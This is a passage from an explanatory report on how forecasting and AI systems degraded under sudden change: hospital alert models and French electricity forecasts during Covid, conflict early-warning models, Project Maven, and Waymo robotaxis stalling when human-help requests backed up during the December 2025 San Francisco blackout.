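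But the net benefit formula gives false alarms very little weight. At the community hospital, the sepsis threshold p was about 2.7%, so p/(1 − p) was about 1/36 and one correct alert offset 36 false ones. The share of patients with a sepsis alert there rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although sepsis was no more common. The rise began before the pandemic, so Covid can't be the whole cause. Net benefit counts those 53 extra alerts per 1,000 patients as a loss equal to missing about one and a half cases. A ward with spare staff might agree, but Michigan's nurses in April 2020 would probably have weighed the alerts differently, because the formula doesn't account for how many alerts a nurse can handle.

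Yearly averages can also hide a short drop in performance. The Munich XGBoost model lost about 3.7 points of AUROC for two months, which would lower a yearly figure by roughly 0.6 points. The community hospital's sepsis model fell from 96.4% in 2019 to 95.5% in 2020. That change was not statistically significant, but it could include a two-month drop as large as Munich's. The team also scored predictions at the end of each stay, when the record was most complete, and several of its members worked for Dedalus, a hospital software company. The study is still good evidence that the pandemic did not damage every hospital model for long.

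### Electricity demand in lockdown

Grid operators must match supply to demand continuously, and they can store little electricity, so they decide a day ahead which power plants to run. The decision depends on a demand forecast. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, describe the kind of model that the French utility EDF relies on. It is a generalised additive model, which adds up separate effects learned from past data:

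y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + ε

Here y is demand, each f is a smooth curve, ε is random error, and each x is an input such as temperature, time of year, day of the week, or demand one day or one week earlier. EDF's researchers fitted 48 such models, one for each half-hour of the day, to data from 2012 to August 2019.

The forecasts' average error was 1.39% of electricity demand from September 2019 to mid-March 2020, and 4.83% from 16 March to 15 April, the first month of lockdown. The typical error grew from about 1,100 MW to nearly 3,000 MW, roughly the output of two or three French nuclear reactors, and EDF's experts had to correct the forecasts by hand.

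The model didn't follow the fall in demand within a day, even though the previous day's demand was among its inputs, because it had learned how demand normally changes from one day to the next. Demand normally jumps on a Monday, when offices reopen, so the model raised Sunday's figure to predict Monday's. In lockdown every day resembled a Saturday, and the jump was much smaller. When Obst and colleagues let the model adjust to the new data, the link between Sunday's demand and Monday's weakened the most, and the temperature effects hardly changed.

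Grid operators elsewhere had mixed results. Chen, Yang and Zhang (2020), in *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, compared published day-ahead forecasts for randomly selected days in April 2019 and April 2020. California's operator over-forecast demand by an average of 1.28% in 2019 and 5.39% in 2020, even though people had been at home for about a month and staff had already adjusted the forecasts by hand. Germany's forecast was on average 3.51% too low in 2019 and 2.49% too high in 2020, a smaller error. Chen and colleagues describe the errors in both places as significantly larger in 2020, but these averages don't support that for Germany.

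In Portugal, the models that forecast electricity demand best in an ordinary year lost the most accuracy in spring 2020. *In Search of Deep Learning Architectures for Load Forecasting* (Pelekis, Schoinas and colleagues, 2023) compared three kinds of neural network on national demand. In 2019, N-BEATS had an average error of 2.00%, an LSTM (a network that processes a sequence step by step) had 2.09%, and a temporal convolutional network had 2.24%. When the team retrained the models on data up to 2018 and tested them on 2020, N-BEATS and the LSTM had much larger errors in spring, while the convolutional network lost much less accuracy.

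Pelekis and colleagues suggest that the convolutional network had less to unlearn because it had fitted past data less closely. They recommend it to companies that can't monitor and retrain their models constantly, and N-BEATS to those that can. The explanation is reasonable but untested, and three networks in one country are a small sample. The experiment also left out weather data and did not run a simple method through 2020 for comparison.

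### Repairing a forecast while demand is changing

Online updating means adjusting a model after each new observation instead of retraining it periodically. The simplest version gives recent days more weight. If an observation's weight halves every 30 days, a week into a lockdown only 15% of the total weight is on lockdown days, and the forecast still mostly reflects normal life. Halving the weight every seven days would raise that share to 50%, but the model would then follow random fluctuations in ordinary weeks. Obst and colleagues chose their rate by testing on the last year of ordinary data, so it was probably too slow for a sudden change.

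A Kalman filter can vary its speed. It keeps an estimate of how uncertain each correction to the model is, and uses that to decide how far to trust the latest miss. With a single correction added to the forecast, the update is

new correction = old correction + K × (actual demand − forecast), with K = P/(P + σ²)

where P is the uncertainty about the correction and σ² is the size of ordinary random errors. Suppose the forecast is 60,000 MW and actual demand is 52,000 MW. If P is one twentieth of σ², K is about 0.05 and the next forecast drops by only about 380 MW, because the filter treats most of the miss as noise. If engineers raise P to four times σ², K is 0.8 and the next forecast drops by 6,400 MW.

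EDF's researchers did something similar with ten multipliers, most of them applied to the model's separate effects. They reset the uncertainty to a high value at the start of the lockdown, which required a person to signal the change to the filter. They also tried fine-tuning, which starts from the model's old parameters and takes 50 to 100 small training steps on the new data, to move the model towards the new pattern without discarding the old one.

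Both methods need at least one day of lockdown data. To forecast the first day, the team used data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. They measured how the parameters of an Italian model shifted, scaled the shift to the size of French demand, and added it to the French model. They also ran the original model as if every day were a Saturday. They then combined all the forecasts, giving more weight to those that had recently been accurate.

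| Method | Can help from | Average error, 16 March–15 April | Average error, 16 April–7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | (baseline) | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Every day a Saturday | Day 1 | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Adjustment from Italy | Day 1 | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| More weight on recent days | Day 2 | 3.94% | 1.97% |
| Kalman filter without reset | Day 2 | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter with reset | Day 2 | 2.73% | 1.62% |
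| Fine-tuning | Day 2 | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Weighted combination | Day 1 | 2.54% | 1.49% |

On its own, the Saturday rule was worse than doing nothing, but adding it improved the combination, which without it had an error of 3.01% in the first month. The other methods forecast too much demand and the Saturday rule too little, so their errors partly cancelled. The Italian adjustment helped at first but later became harmful because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand.

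The results are probably better than EDF could have achieved in real time, because Obst and colleagues used actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts and designed the methods after seeing how the lockdown changed demand.

Another approach is to add an input that the old model lacked, as Chen and colleagues did with daily data from Google and Apple on how much people were travelling. In principle, this turns part of the concept shift into covariate shift. The usual relationship between the day of the week and power demand no longer holds in a lockdown, but a model with data on how many people are at home may still be able to predict how much power they use.

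One study tested neural networks that forecast electricity demand in 12 regions of the US and Europe from 1 to 15 May 2020. A network trained on data from 2018 and 2019 had an average error of 11.4%. Retraining it on data from 15 February to 30 April barely helped (11.3%), and it made the forecasts worse in seven regions. Adding travel data cut the error to 5.4%. Pooling several regions, so that each could learn from places at a different stage of lockdown, cut it to 3.1%. Without pooling, the retrained and travel-data models had much larger errors in the second test week than in the first, which suggests they had overfitted to a short period.

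In *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19*, Prabowo, Chen and colleagues (2023) had less success with data on people's movements. They used pedestrian counts from street sensors to forecast electricity demand in 13 groups of buildings in Melbourne, and the counts improved the best model in only five. A single block's power use may have little to do with how many people walk past it.

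### How long the repairs took

Obst and colleagues' figures give a rough timetable of each method's recovery, though they do not report the exact day. In the first two days, the original model's typical error was 3,005 MW. The Kalman filter reduced this by only about a tenth, to 2,674 MW, while the Italian adjustment reduced it by a third, to 1,984 MW. Over the first month, the best methods still had about twice their ordinary error. After mid-April, their errors were nearly back to normal, as demand had settled into a new pattern that was easier to forecast.

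The travel-data models had about six weeks of lockdown to learn from before their first test forecast, with 48 demand readings a day in the French data. A hospital would have had to wait longer for a comparable amount of evidence. Munich recorded 22 deaths after surgery in the whole first wave, and the wave had passed by the time there were enough deaths to retrain a model.

Experts can correct a forecast almost immediately. A forecaster who sees that yesterday's figure was 8% too high can lower today's, or tell the model to treat the day as a weekend. But someone has to notice the pattern and guess how long it will last. In California, a month of such corrections was not enough to prevent errors in April. Banks made similar manual adjustments to their credit models during the pandemic.

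The lag was tolerable in 2020 because lockdowns lasted for weeks and reduced demand. Forecasting too much demand wastes money and can strain the grid with surplus power, but it rarely causes blackouts. A cold snap lasts only a few days, so a fix that needs a month of data comes too late. It also raises demand, so the forecast is too low, which is more likely to cause blackouts.

### Simpler models and human forecasters

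Learned models that were not updated did badly in lockdown, sometimes worse than very simple rules. Prabowo and colleagues report the errors of every method for one of the Melbourne building groups. Before the pandemic, a forecast that repeated last week's demand had an average error of 45 kWh, and nearly all the learned models beat it, most with errors of 12 to 25 kWh. In the first lockdown, repeating last week's demand had an error of 57 kWh, while the learned models that were not updated had errors of 76 to 194 kWh. Neural networks that updated after each reading had errors of about 12 to 38 kWh.

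That comparison puts the fixed models at a disadvantage, because they had learned from only the first three months of data, from early 2018. Lockdown itself was not especially difficult to forecast with the updated models. In 10 of the 13 building groups, the best method had a smaller error in the first lockdown than before it, partly because empty offices use less power and their use varies less.

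Before the lockdown in France, EDF's model had an error of 1.39%, against 4.10% for ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extrapolates from recent demand alone. In the first month of lockdown, the errors rose to 4.83% and 5.44%, leaving EDF's model only slightly ahead. A model that also uses weekdays, seasons and habits has little advantage over one that doesn't when those habits stop.

The evidence on human forecasters is thinner. The study doesn't include EDF's corrected forecasts, so it doesn't show whether the experts beat the Kalman filter. Obst and colleagues cite an earlier French study in which a self-adjusting statistical model, with lockdown days treated as non-working days, forecast demand significantly better than the national grid operator. Evidence from Germany points the other way, but only weakly. The operator's manually adjusted forecast was 2.49% too high in April 2020,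 while Chen and colleagues' best network had an average error of 4.52% there in early May. These figures cover different dates and measure error differently, since in the operator's figure, forecasts that are too high on some days partly cancel those that are too low on others.

A frozen neural network seems to be a poor stand-in for the models operators were using. Chen and colleagues' frozen network had an error of 22.7% for France in early May, while EDF's original model, also without repairs, averaged 3.12% over the surrounding weeks. The main improvement Chen and colleagues report, an error about a quarter as large, is relative to that frozen network.

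### Extreme cold and the Texas blackouts

Winter Storm Uri hit Texas in February 2021, and the resulting power cuts contributed to more than 200 deaths. Abubakkar, Debnath and Mia (2026) claim in the introduction to *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* that operators arranged too little generation because traditional forecasts had badly underestimated demand. Their paper doesn't test this claim. The storm is a weak example of a forecasting failure because US regulators who investigated the outages attributed most of the lost generation to frozen equipment and fuel that failed to arrive.

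A better forecast a day ahead would have let the operator call up every available plant and ask people to use less electricity, but it could not have thawed frozen gas wells. A better estimate of the worst winter demand, made a year or more earlier, might have helped more because it could have justified protecting plants and pipelines against the cold. That estimate comes from a planning study, which a model that predicts the next hour or day can't replace.

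Demand data from Winter Storm Uri are misleading because they record the power the grid delivered during the blackouts, which was less than people would have used. Unless developers correct the data for those hours, a model trained on them learns that demand falls in the most extreme cold.

Abubakkar and colleagues trained an electricity demand model on Texas data from 2018 to 2022, which include the February 2021 winter storm, and tested it on data from 2024 and 2025. The model combines two neural networks, and its training loss includes added penalties. One penalty applies when a prediction strays too far from a U-shaped curve linking temperature to demand. The curve puts demand at about 51,000 MW at 0 °C and nearly 83,000 MW at −14.2 °C, the coldest temperature in the data. Another penalty applies when predicted demand jumps by more than about 4,800 MW in an hour, a change seen in only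 0.5% of the training hours. The curve lets the designers choose how the model extrapolates to conditions with few examples.

The system's average error was 1.18% over the whole test period and 2.07% on 142 cases flagged as extreme. The penalties reduced the typical error on the extreme cases by 14.7%, from 1,861 to 1,587 MW. An LSTM from the group's earlier work, tested on the same data, had an average error of 2.20% overall and 4.30% on the extreme cases. In 2025, members of the same group had reported an error of 1.3% on extreme events in 2024 for another type of neural network, but they defined extreme events differently, so the figures aren't comparable.

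These errors are small, and the test period included an Arctic outbreak in January 2024 and a heat dome that summer, but it was still a mild test of a crisis. The team flagged a case as extreme when demand was unusually far from that month's median, so the set can include hours that were odd but not dangerous. None of the storms was as severe as Uri, which was already in the model's training data.

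The paper also compares its model with a weak baseline, a linear regression with an average error of 7,390 MW, or 11.1%. Demand changed by less than 4,800 MW from one hour to the next in 99.5% of the training hours, so a forecast that repeated the last reading would almost certainly have beaten the regression by a wide margin. The paper doesn't report that comparison.

The test covered only forecasts made one hour ahead. At that point, a control room has the latest demand reading, which already reflects most of the effect of the cold, and it has little time to start a large power plant. Operators preparing for a storm need forecasts a day or more ahead, which rely on weather forecasts that may be wrong.

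## War, where an opponent changes the conditions

Lockdowns and heatwaves disrupt forecasting models by accident, but an opponent in war changes conditions on purpose, and gains most by creating those in which a system makes the most mistakes. If an opponent could raise the share of crisis decisions from 1% to 50%, the invented system's accuracy would fall from 98.8% to 89.5%, even though it would perform no worse in crises or in normal conditions.

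Worst-group accuracy is a pessimistic measure for a hospital or a bank, but it is closer to what a system will achieve in war, where an opponent can create the conditions the system handles worst. It is still a limit rather than a forecast, because the opponent has to discover the weakness first, and creating those conditions takes effort. Armies also have few examples of wartime conditions to train on, because peacetime footage mostly shows undamaged equipment on familiar ground, with crews who have no urgent reason to hide it.

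There is plenty of evidence on how well AI forecasts where people will fight, but very little on how well it recognises vehicles and people in wartime images.

### Continued fighting and new outbreaks

The Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS), run by Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. The number it has to predict is usually zero. ViEWS's *Forecasting fatalities* (2022) reports that nobody died in such fighting in 87.5% of country-months between 1990 and 2020. Where people did die, the median was 28 deaths a month and the mean was 173, because a few wars were extremely deadly.

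The team measures errors on a logarithmic scale, where an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of about 2.7. One month ahead, a simple average of its models had a mean squared error of 0.23 over all country-months in the test period, but 1.08 in months when people died. In those months, forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of nearly three, so if the forecast was 100 deaths, the actual number could easily be 35 or 280. Twelve months ahead, the factor was about 3.5.

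These forecasts depend mostly on past violence. The number of recent deaths in a country accounts, on its own, for about 91% of the variation in the system's predictions six months ahead. That figure describes the predictions, not the deaths that followed. Measures of democracy and infant mortality account for about 17%. In ViEWS's 2020 forecasting contest, the competing teams struggled to beat a forecast of no change from the previous period. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) describes a model that uses only past patterns of conflict. Over 36 months, only ViEWS's best combination of models did marginally better.

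That model had a high AUROC of 0.93, but its average precision was only 0.27. Average precision is roughly the share of warnings that prove correct, averaged over stricter and looser alarm settings. The two scores differ because the AUROC does not account for how rare conflict is.

In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2021), Mueller and Rauh separated outbreaks that are easy to predict from those that are difficult. They counted an outbreak whenever a country had a battle death after at least one month without any, and left out months of ongoing fighting. Just after a conflict stops, the chance that it restarts is close to 40%. Almost 90% of outbreaks come within two years of the last one. After ten peaceful years the monthly risk is about 0.2%, and Mueller and Rauh call predicting those outbreaks the hard problem.

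The researchers trained a random forest, which averages the answers of hundreds of decision trees. Its inputs were the time since a country's last fighting, at three levels of severity, and the mix of topics in news coverage of the country. A program extracted the topics from more than 4 million articles. From 2005 to 2020, the researchers retrained the model every month and tested it on the following month, so the training data never included the period being predicted.

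| Input | AUROC, all outbreaks | AUROC, after ten years of peace |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict history | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News topics | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Conflict history is nearly useless for predicting outbreaks in peaceful countries, where its score of 0.53 is no better than guessing within the margin of error. The model can still learn something about these unprecedented outbreaks from news topics. Before them, newspapers wrote almost twice as much about terrorism as in other months, and less about trade and the economy. The model's score is uncertain (0.71 to 0.86) because there were so few of these outbreaks.

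An AUROC of 0.79 is hard to act on when outbreaks are this rare. VoxEU's *Why we fail to prevent civil wars* describes a related model that caught almost 90% of civil wars a year ahead but raised false alarms in 20% of the cases where none began. Civil wars begin in roughly 2% of cases, so in 1,000 cases the model would catch about 18 of 20 outbreaks and raise 196 false alarms. About one warning in twelve would be right. If the rate were 0.2%, about one warning in 112 would be right.

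Whether that is good enough depends on what prevention costs. *The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025), the record of a European Commission workshop, mentions a study made with the International Monetary Fund in which each dollar spent on prevention saved up to $103. If every correct warning led to that maximum saving and every intervention cost the same, acting on all warnings would save slightly less than it cost if one in 112 were correct, and more than eight times what it cost if one in twelve were.

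Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the United Nations Development Programme, told The Economist (*Cloudy, with a chance of revolt*, 2026) that his team finds three public models useful once a conflict is under way, but that all models appear unreliable on new conflicts. This is one team's judgement, but the models' scores are consistent with it.

### Ukraine in 2022 and Iran in 2026

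ViEWS had no forecast for Ukraine before the Russian invasion of February 2022 because it covered only Africa and the Middle East. The choice looked sensible, since those regions had seen about 90% of the world's conflict deaths in the previous twenty years. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, about 62% of battle deaths worldwide, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026).

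Researchers had built most conflict models to predict civil wars, and machine learning had not succeeded in predicting wars between states, as HCSS's *Catching the trigger* points out. The records also understated the danger. An essay in La Vie des idées notes that one well-known index had rated the conflict between Russia and Ukraine 2 out of 5, or "non-violent", and that PRIO's dataset coded Russia's 2008 intervention in Georgia as a civil war. A model trained on such labels would have had little chance to learn what precedes an invasion.

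Conflict Forecast, Mueller and Rauh's news-based project, covers most of the world, but its public record on Russia consists mainly of signals that researchers identified afterwards. The National's *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion* (2023) reports a surge in Russian discussion of conflict several months before the seizure of Crimea in 2014 and another surge two months before the Wagner mutiny of 2023, but gives no figure for the months before February 2022. In the same article, the head of the American company Rhombus Power claims that its system warned of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine months ahead. The company may be right, but outsiders cannot check without a dated probability and a count of the system's false alarms.

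A useful warning about Ukraine had to predict escalation rather than conflict alone, because people had been dying in fighting in the east of the country since 2014. A model that predicted at least one battle death each month could have been right every time and still missed the 2022 invasion.

Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* page shows human forecasters' combined estimate of an invasion rising from 35% on 12 December 2021 to 52% on 18 January, 75% on 19 February and 89% just before the attack. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether more than 50,000 Russian troops would enter, and its crowd also finished at 89%. Many specialists did worse. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* attributes their error to the assumption that Russia would avoid a war that was certain to harm it so much. The specialists and the crowds could all read about the troops on the border, information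 that a model based on past deaths could not use.

ViEWS did cover Iran. In December 2025, PRIO (2025) published the system's forecast of the ten countries with the most battle deaths in 2026. Iran was not among them, and the forecast for the tenth, Burkina Faso, was 1,200 deaths for the whole year. Then the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. *Raleigh Report April 2026* (2026), from ACLED, a non-profit that records violent events worldwide, counts 1,347 deaths in Iran in 32 days. ACLED and ViEWS count deaths differently, but Iran probably passed Burkina Faso's full-year forecast in about a month.

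Iran's absence from the list doesn't prove that the model failed, because ViEWS published a mean over possible futures. If the model had given Iran a 10% chance of a war with 10,000 deaths and a 90% chance of none, the mean would have been 1,000, and Iran would still have missed the list. Judging the model on Iran alone, a case picked after the war began, also runs into a problem known from weather forecasting as the forecaster's dilemma. A fair test would need the probabilities for every country, including those where nothing happened. The ViEWS team has moved towards publishing such probabilities, which would make its forecasts easier to judge after the next surprise.

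PRIO also reports that the system correctly named seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. Since wars tend to continue, the previous year's list might have done about as well, but PRIO doesn't give that comparison. Before the Iran war, ACLED's staff warned that Iran's leaders might consider a foreign attack less dangerous than giving in, but they didn't attach a probability to the warning.

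Opponents can also interfere with the data used to make forecasts. Schvitz and colleagues report panellists' complaints that armed groups manipulate conflict data, and a security consultant told The Economist that disinformation campaigns are making social media a poorer predictor. Unlike weather forecasts, forecasts of unrest can also affect the events they predict. Scognamillo worries that such a forecast, right or wrong, may tempt a government to crack down early.

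### Recognising objects in new theatres

The best-known military recognition system is Project Maven, which the US Defense Department started in 2017 to find objects in drone and satellite images. Its first version went to the Middle East that December to analyse video from small reconnaissance drones. A report reposted by UAS Vision says it identified people, cars and types of building with about 60% accuracy a few days into the trials, and about 80% just over a week in, after several software updates. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* also gives about 80% but cites the news site Defense One, so the two accounts may have the same origin. Neither gives the accuracy before deployment, so they don't show how much accuracy fell in the new theatre.

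In a later test, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. Maven therefore missed two and a half times as many objects as the analysts did. But the analysts' accuracy may fall over a long shift because the work is tedious, and a less accurate program could still find more objects in total by processing far more images.

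These figures don't show how accuracy varies with terrain, weather or interference, or how often the programs make false identifications, and this information matters most in a crisis. A program that labelled every vehicle a tank would find every tank, but it would also misidentify every other vehicle. In war a false identification can get civilians killed, so a single score that combines false identifications with missed objects is especially misleading.

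Armies have good reason to keep secret the conditions in which their AI systems fail, because an opponent who knew them could try to create them. This secrecy makes it difficult for outsiders to check a system, even when the military has tested it carefully. The closest public measurements are civilian, such as the accuracy loss that Koh and colleagues found on satellite images from new years and regions. Those changes were not designed to mislead the classifier, so an opponent's deliberate changes could reduce accuracy further, although a military developer may also have prepared better.

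### Retraining during a war

Defenders of wartime AI reply that militaries fight most of a war with updated systems, because developers collect new images, retrain the model and send out the new version. Maven's rise from 60% to 80% is an early example, and Ukraine has since institutionalized this process.

In January 2026 Ukraine opened the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment where companies train models on footage from the front. The Ukrainian defence ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* describes images of aerial targets taken with various sensors, in different weather and at different times of day, with a focus on stopping attack drones. The ministry has millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of drone missions, and Resilience Media notes that some show equipment Russian troops have modified or camouflaged. Peacetime collections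 lack such examples. The headline figures in Euromaidan Press's *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* suggest how fast the collection is growing.

Ukraine has begun sharing its battlefield data with allies to train AI models, a decision Reuters reported in March in *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). Foreign developers submit their code to Ukraine's platform and receive a trained model, but can't copy the footage, according to an official in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*. In August Britain signed an agreement for access to a second Ukrainian database. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said Britain was considering using the data to identify targets.

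These schemes are well documented, but there is little evidence that they help. Ukraine's defence ministry, which has an interest in attracting partners, claims that real combat data "significantly improves the accuracy" of recognition but gives no figures. Britain's agreement shows that another government values the data, but a test on the same footage before and after retraining would be stronger evidence.

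How much retraining helps depends on how long it takes compared with how often the opponent changes something. Suppose each change raises the error rate from e₁ to e₂, retraining brings it back down after L days, and the opponent makes a new change every T days. If L is shorter than T, the average error rate is

e₁ + (L/T) × (e₂ − e₁)

Maven's early error rate was 40% before retraining and 20% after it, eight days later. If each change by an opponent pushed the rate back to 40% and retraining again took eight days to halve it, the average error rate would be about 23% with a change every two months and about 31% with a change every two weeks. With a change every week, the update would always arrive too late and the rate would stay at 40%. CEPA's *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* puts the front-line innovation cycle at months, or sometimes weeks, so retraining in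 eight days would prevent much of the added error, but not all of it. The harm could be worse than the average suggests, because an opponent can time an attack for the days before the update arrives.

Besides computing, the eight days must include time for people to notice the errors, label new images and test the update. The labels are also incomplete, because an object that neither the program nor a person noticed leaves no record to learn from. Operators can correct only the false identifications they see when they look at the object. Skipping the tests would save time but risk sending out a worse model, as may have happened when Munich researchers retrained their hospital models on the first Covid wave.

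Fast retraining helps much less in conflict forecasting because there are very few new outbreaks to learn from. Mueller and Rauh already update their model every month, but a hundred countries that had been at peace for ten years would produce only two or three new outbreaks a year if each had a monthly risk of 0.2%.

Recognition systems face a similar shortage in the first days of a war, before the loop has any footage. Shared Ukrainian data should help an ally during those days, provided that the ally's war resembles Ukraine's in terrain, equipment and opponent. Similarly, data from Italy's lockdown helped France's electricity forecasters only while demand in the two countries moved alike.

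## Handing over to people: robotaxis in blackouts and floods

Retraining takes days at best, so designers usually add a faster safeguard that makes a system stop, decline to answer or hand over to a person when it detects unfamiliar conditions. The most public tests of this safeguard have involved robotaxis. During a San Francisco blackout in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent requests for help as designed, but too few people were available to answer them. In 2026, some of the company's cars drove into floodwater and closed roadworks when they should have stopped.

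### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

Out-of-distribution detection estimates whether an input comes from outside the training distribution by scoring how unusual it is. The simplest score is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its top answer, and a low value counts as a warning. Other detectors measure how far the input lies from the training examples in one of the network's hidden layers. Developers then choose a threshold, often one that lets 95% of ordinary cases through, and the system hands every case beyond it to a person.

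Selective prediction aims to hand over the cases that the model would get wrong, whether or not they look unusual. The model answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold t, and two numbers describe the result:

Coverage = cases answered / all cases

Selective risk = errors among the cases answered / cases answered

Raising t lowers coverage. It also lowers selective risk if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, raising t gives people more work without making the remaining answers more accurate.

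Suppose the invented system from the section on averages has a detector that flags 5% of ordinary decisions and 80% of crisis decisions. The flagged decisions go to the skilled team, which is wrong 3% of the time on ordinary days and 10% of the time in crises. If flagged and unflagged decisions are equally hard, harm falls from 2,099 units a year to about 1,309. It would be slightly lower, at 1,297 units, if the team made every decision itself.

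The team's workload is a bigger problem. The team handles 5 of every 100 decisions on an ordinary day and 80 in a crisis. A better detector would increase the difference because it would flag more of the decisions in a crisis. A company that hires only enough people for ordinary days will therefore be short of staff in a crisis, especially if its detector works well.

Detectors do well on inputs that are plainly out of place, such as a holiday photograph given to a model that reads X-rays, but worse on small departures from the training data, which are more common in practice. They can also flag a harmless change, such as a new camera, and miss a harmful one, such as a change in which of a lender's applicants repay.

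A system's confidence can also mislead. Some neural networks become more confident on inputs far from their training data, and the newer language-model agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested were no better than older ones at telling their successes from their failures on general-assistant tasks.

### The San Francisco blackout

A Waymo car has no driver on board, but it can send a question to a remote worker, called a fleet response agent, who looks at live video from the car's cameras and replies. Waymo compares this to a "phone-a-friend", according to a document on the Oregon Legislature website. The car stays in control throughout and does not rely on the agent's answer alone.

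On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a human agent to confirm before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood waiting in streets that were already jammed. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and it had worked in smaller outages.

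On this account, the cars' ability to drive through a dark junction was not the main problem. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, took a similar view. He told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested other possible causes, such as the outage cutting the wireless link or the cars rejecting the agents' suggestions. He also suspected that companies in the industry had poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when too many came in, and Waymo's explanation fits that suspicion best. However, Waymo is the only source for the 7,000 figure, and a backlog is less embarrassing for the company than bad driving.

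City supervisors held a hearing on 2 March 2026. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is probably a mistake, because Waymo had hundreds of cars in the city and one car can stop many times.

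If all of those stops happened at dark signals, there was about one for every four successful crossings, which is hard to reconcile with "occasionally". Some of the cars may have been stuck in traffic, though, and nobody counted the human drivers who were stopped for two minutes in the same jam.

SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

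City dispatchers couldn't get the cars moved quickly either. They made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, including one with a 53-minute wait, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers to the hotline, so the backup for stuck cars failed for the same reason the cars were stuck. The mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked her to clear the streets, which Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) says the company did.

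Responses were also slow outside the blackout. *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises city records obtained by the magazine Fast Company. Since 2024, calls from the city's traffic management centre to Waymo about stalled cars have averaged about 20 minutes, with no sign of improvement. Wilkins is openly hostile to the company, but the figures come from the city.

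### How the backlog grows

A small example of a queue shows why waits can go from negligible to very long within minutes. The numbers are invented because Waymo refused to tell supervisors how many remote workers it has per car.

Suppose staff can clear μ = 20 requests a minute and cars normally send 16. The staff are busy 80% of the time, and waits are short. Then the lights go out and demand rises to λ = 48 a minute. After t minutes,

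Requests waiting = (λ − μ) × t

Wait for a new request = requests waiting / μ

After 30 minutes, 28 × 30 = 840 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait 840 / 20 = 42 minutes, up from seconds before demand tripled. If demand then falls straight back to 16 requests a minute, staff reduce the backlog by only 4 requests a minute and need another three and a half hours to clear it.

The company could hire more staff, but keeping up with the surge would take 2.4 times as many, and they would be busy only a third of the time on ordinary days. Doubling the staff would cut the wait 30 minutes into the blackout to 6 minutes. Alternatively, if the company got the cars to send 60% fewer questions, they would send about 19 a minute in the blackout and no lasting backlog would form.

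Waymo chose mainly to have its cars ask human agents fewer questions. Its director of product management told the hearing that the company can now inform the whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars can cross junctions without working traffic lights and without contacting an agent. The company also told the city that it had set up a triage system to handle the most urgent problems first and given its hotline dispatchers more training.

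Triage matters because stopped robotaxis can block one another, which the simple queue leaves out. A stopped car sends no new requests, so the backlog can't exceed the size of the fleet, but any robotaxis it blocks then need help too. Smith noticed this in pictures of the blackout and argues that some cars have to move before others can. Answering requests in the order they arrive could therefore prolong the jam, even with enough staff.

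Sending outage information to the fleet is a sensible fix for dark traffic lights, but it helps much less in a crisis that raises different questions. An earthquake could put rubble in the road and cut the wireless network. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after a company mishandles a blackout, regulators should demand some proof that it can handle an earthquake.

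*When Self-Driving Cars Won’t Drive* reports that nearly 60 cars run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, lost contact with its servers on 28 June 2022, one of at least four such failures in about two months. The cars couldn't move for long periods, and Cruise's agents could not have helped them without a connection, however many were on duty.

When an automated car can't continue its trip, it should reach a state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. Smith has argued for years that the industry standard should set minimum requirements for this state. He thinks a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for advice, where a human driver would not, should arguably count as needing a human on standby, which is a lower level of automation than robotaxi companies claim.

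### Stopping or driving on in a flood

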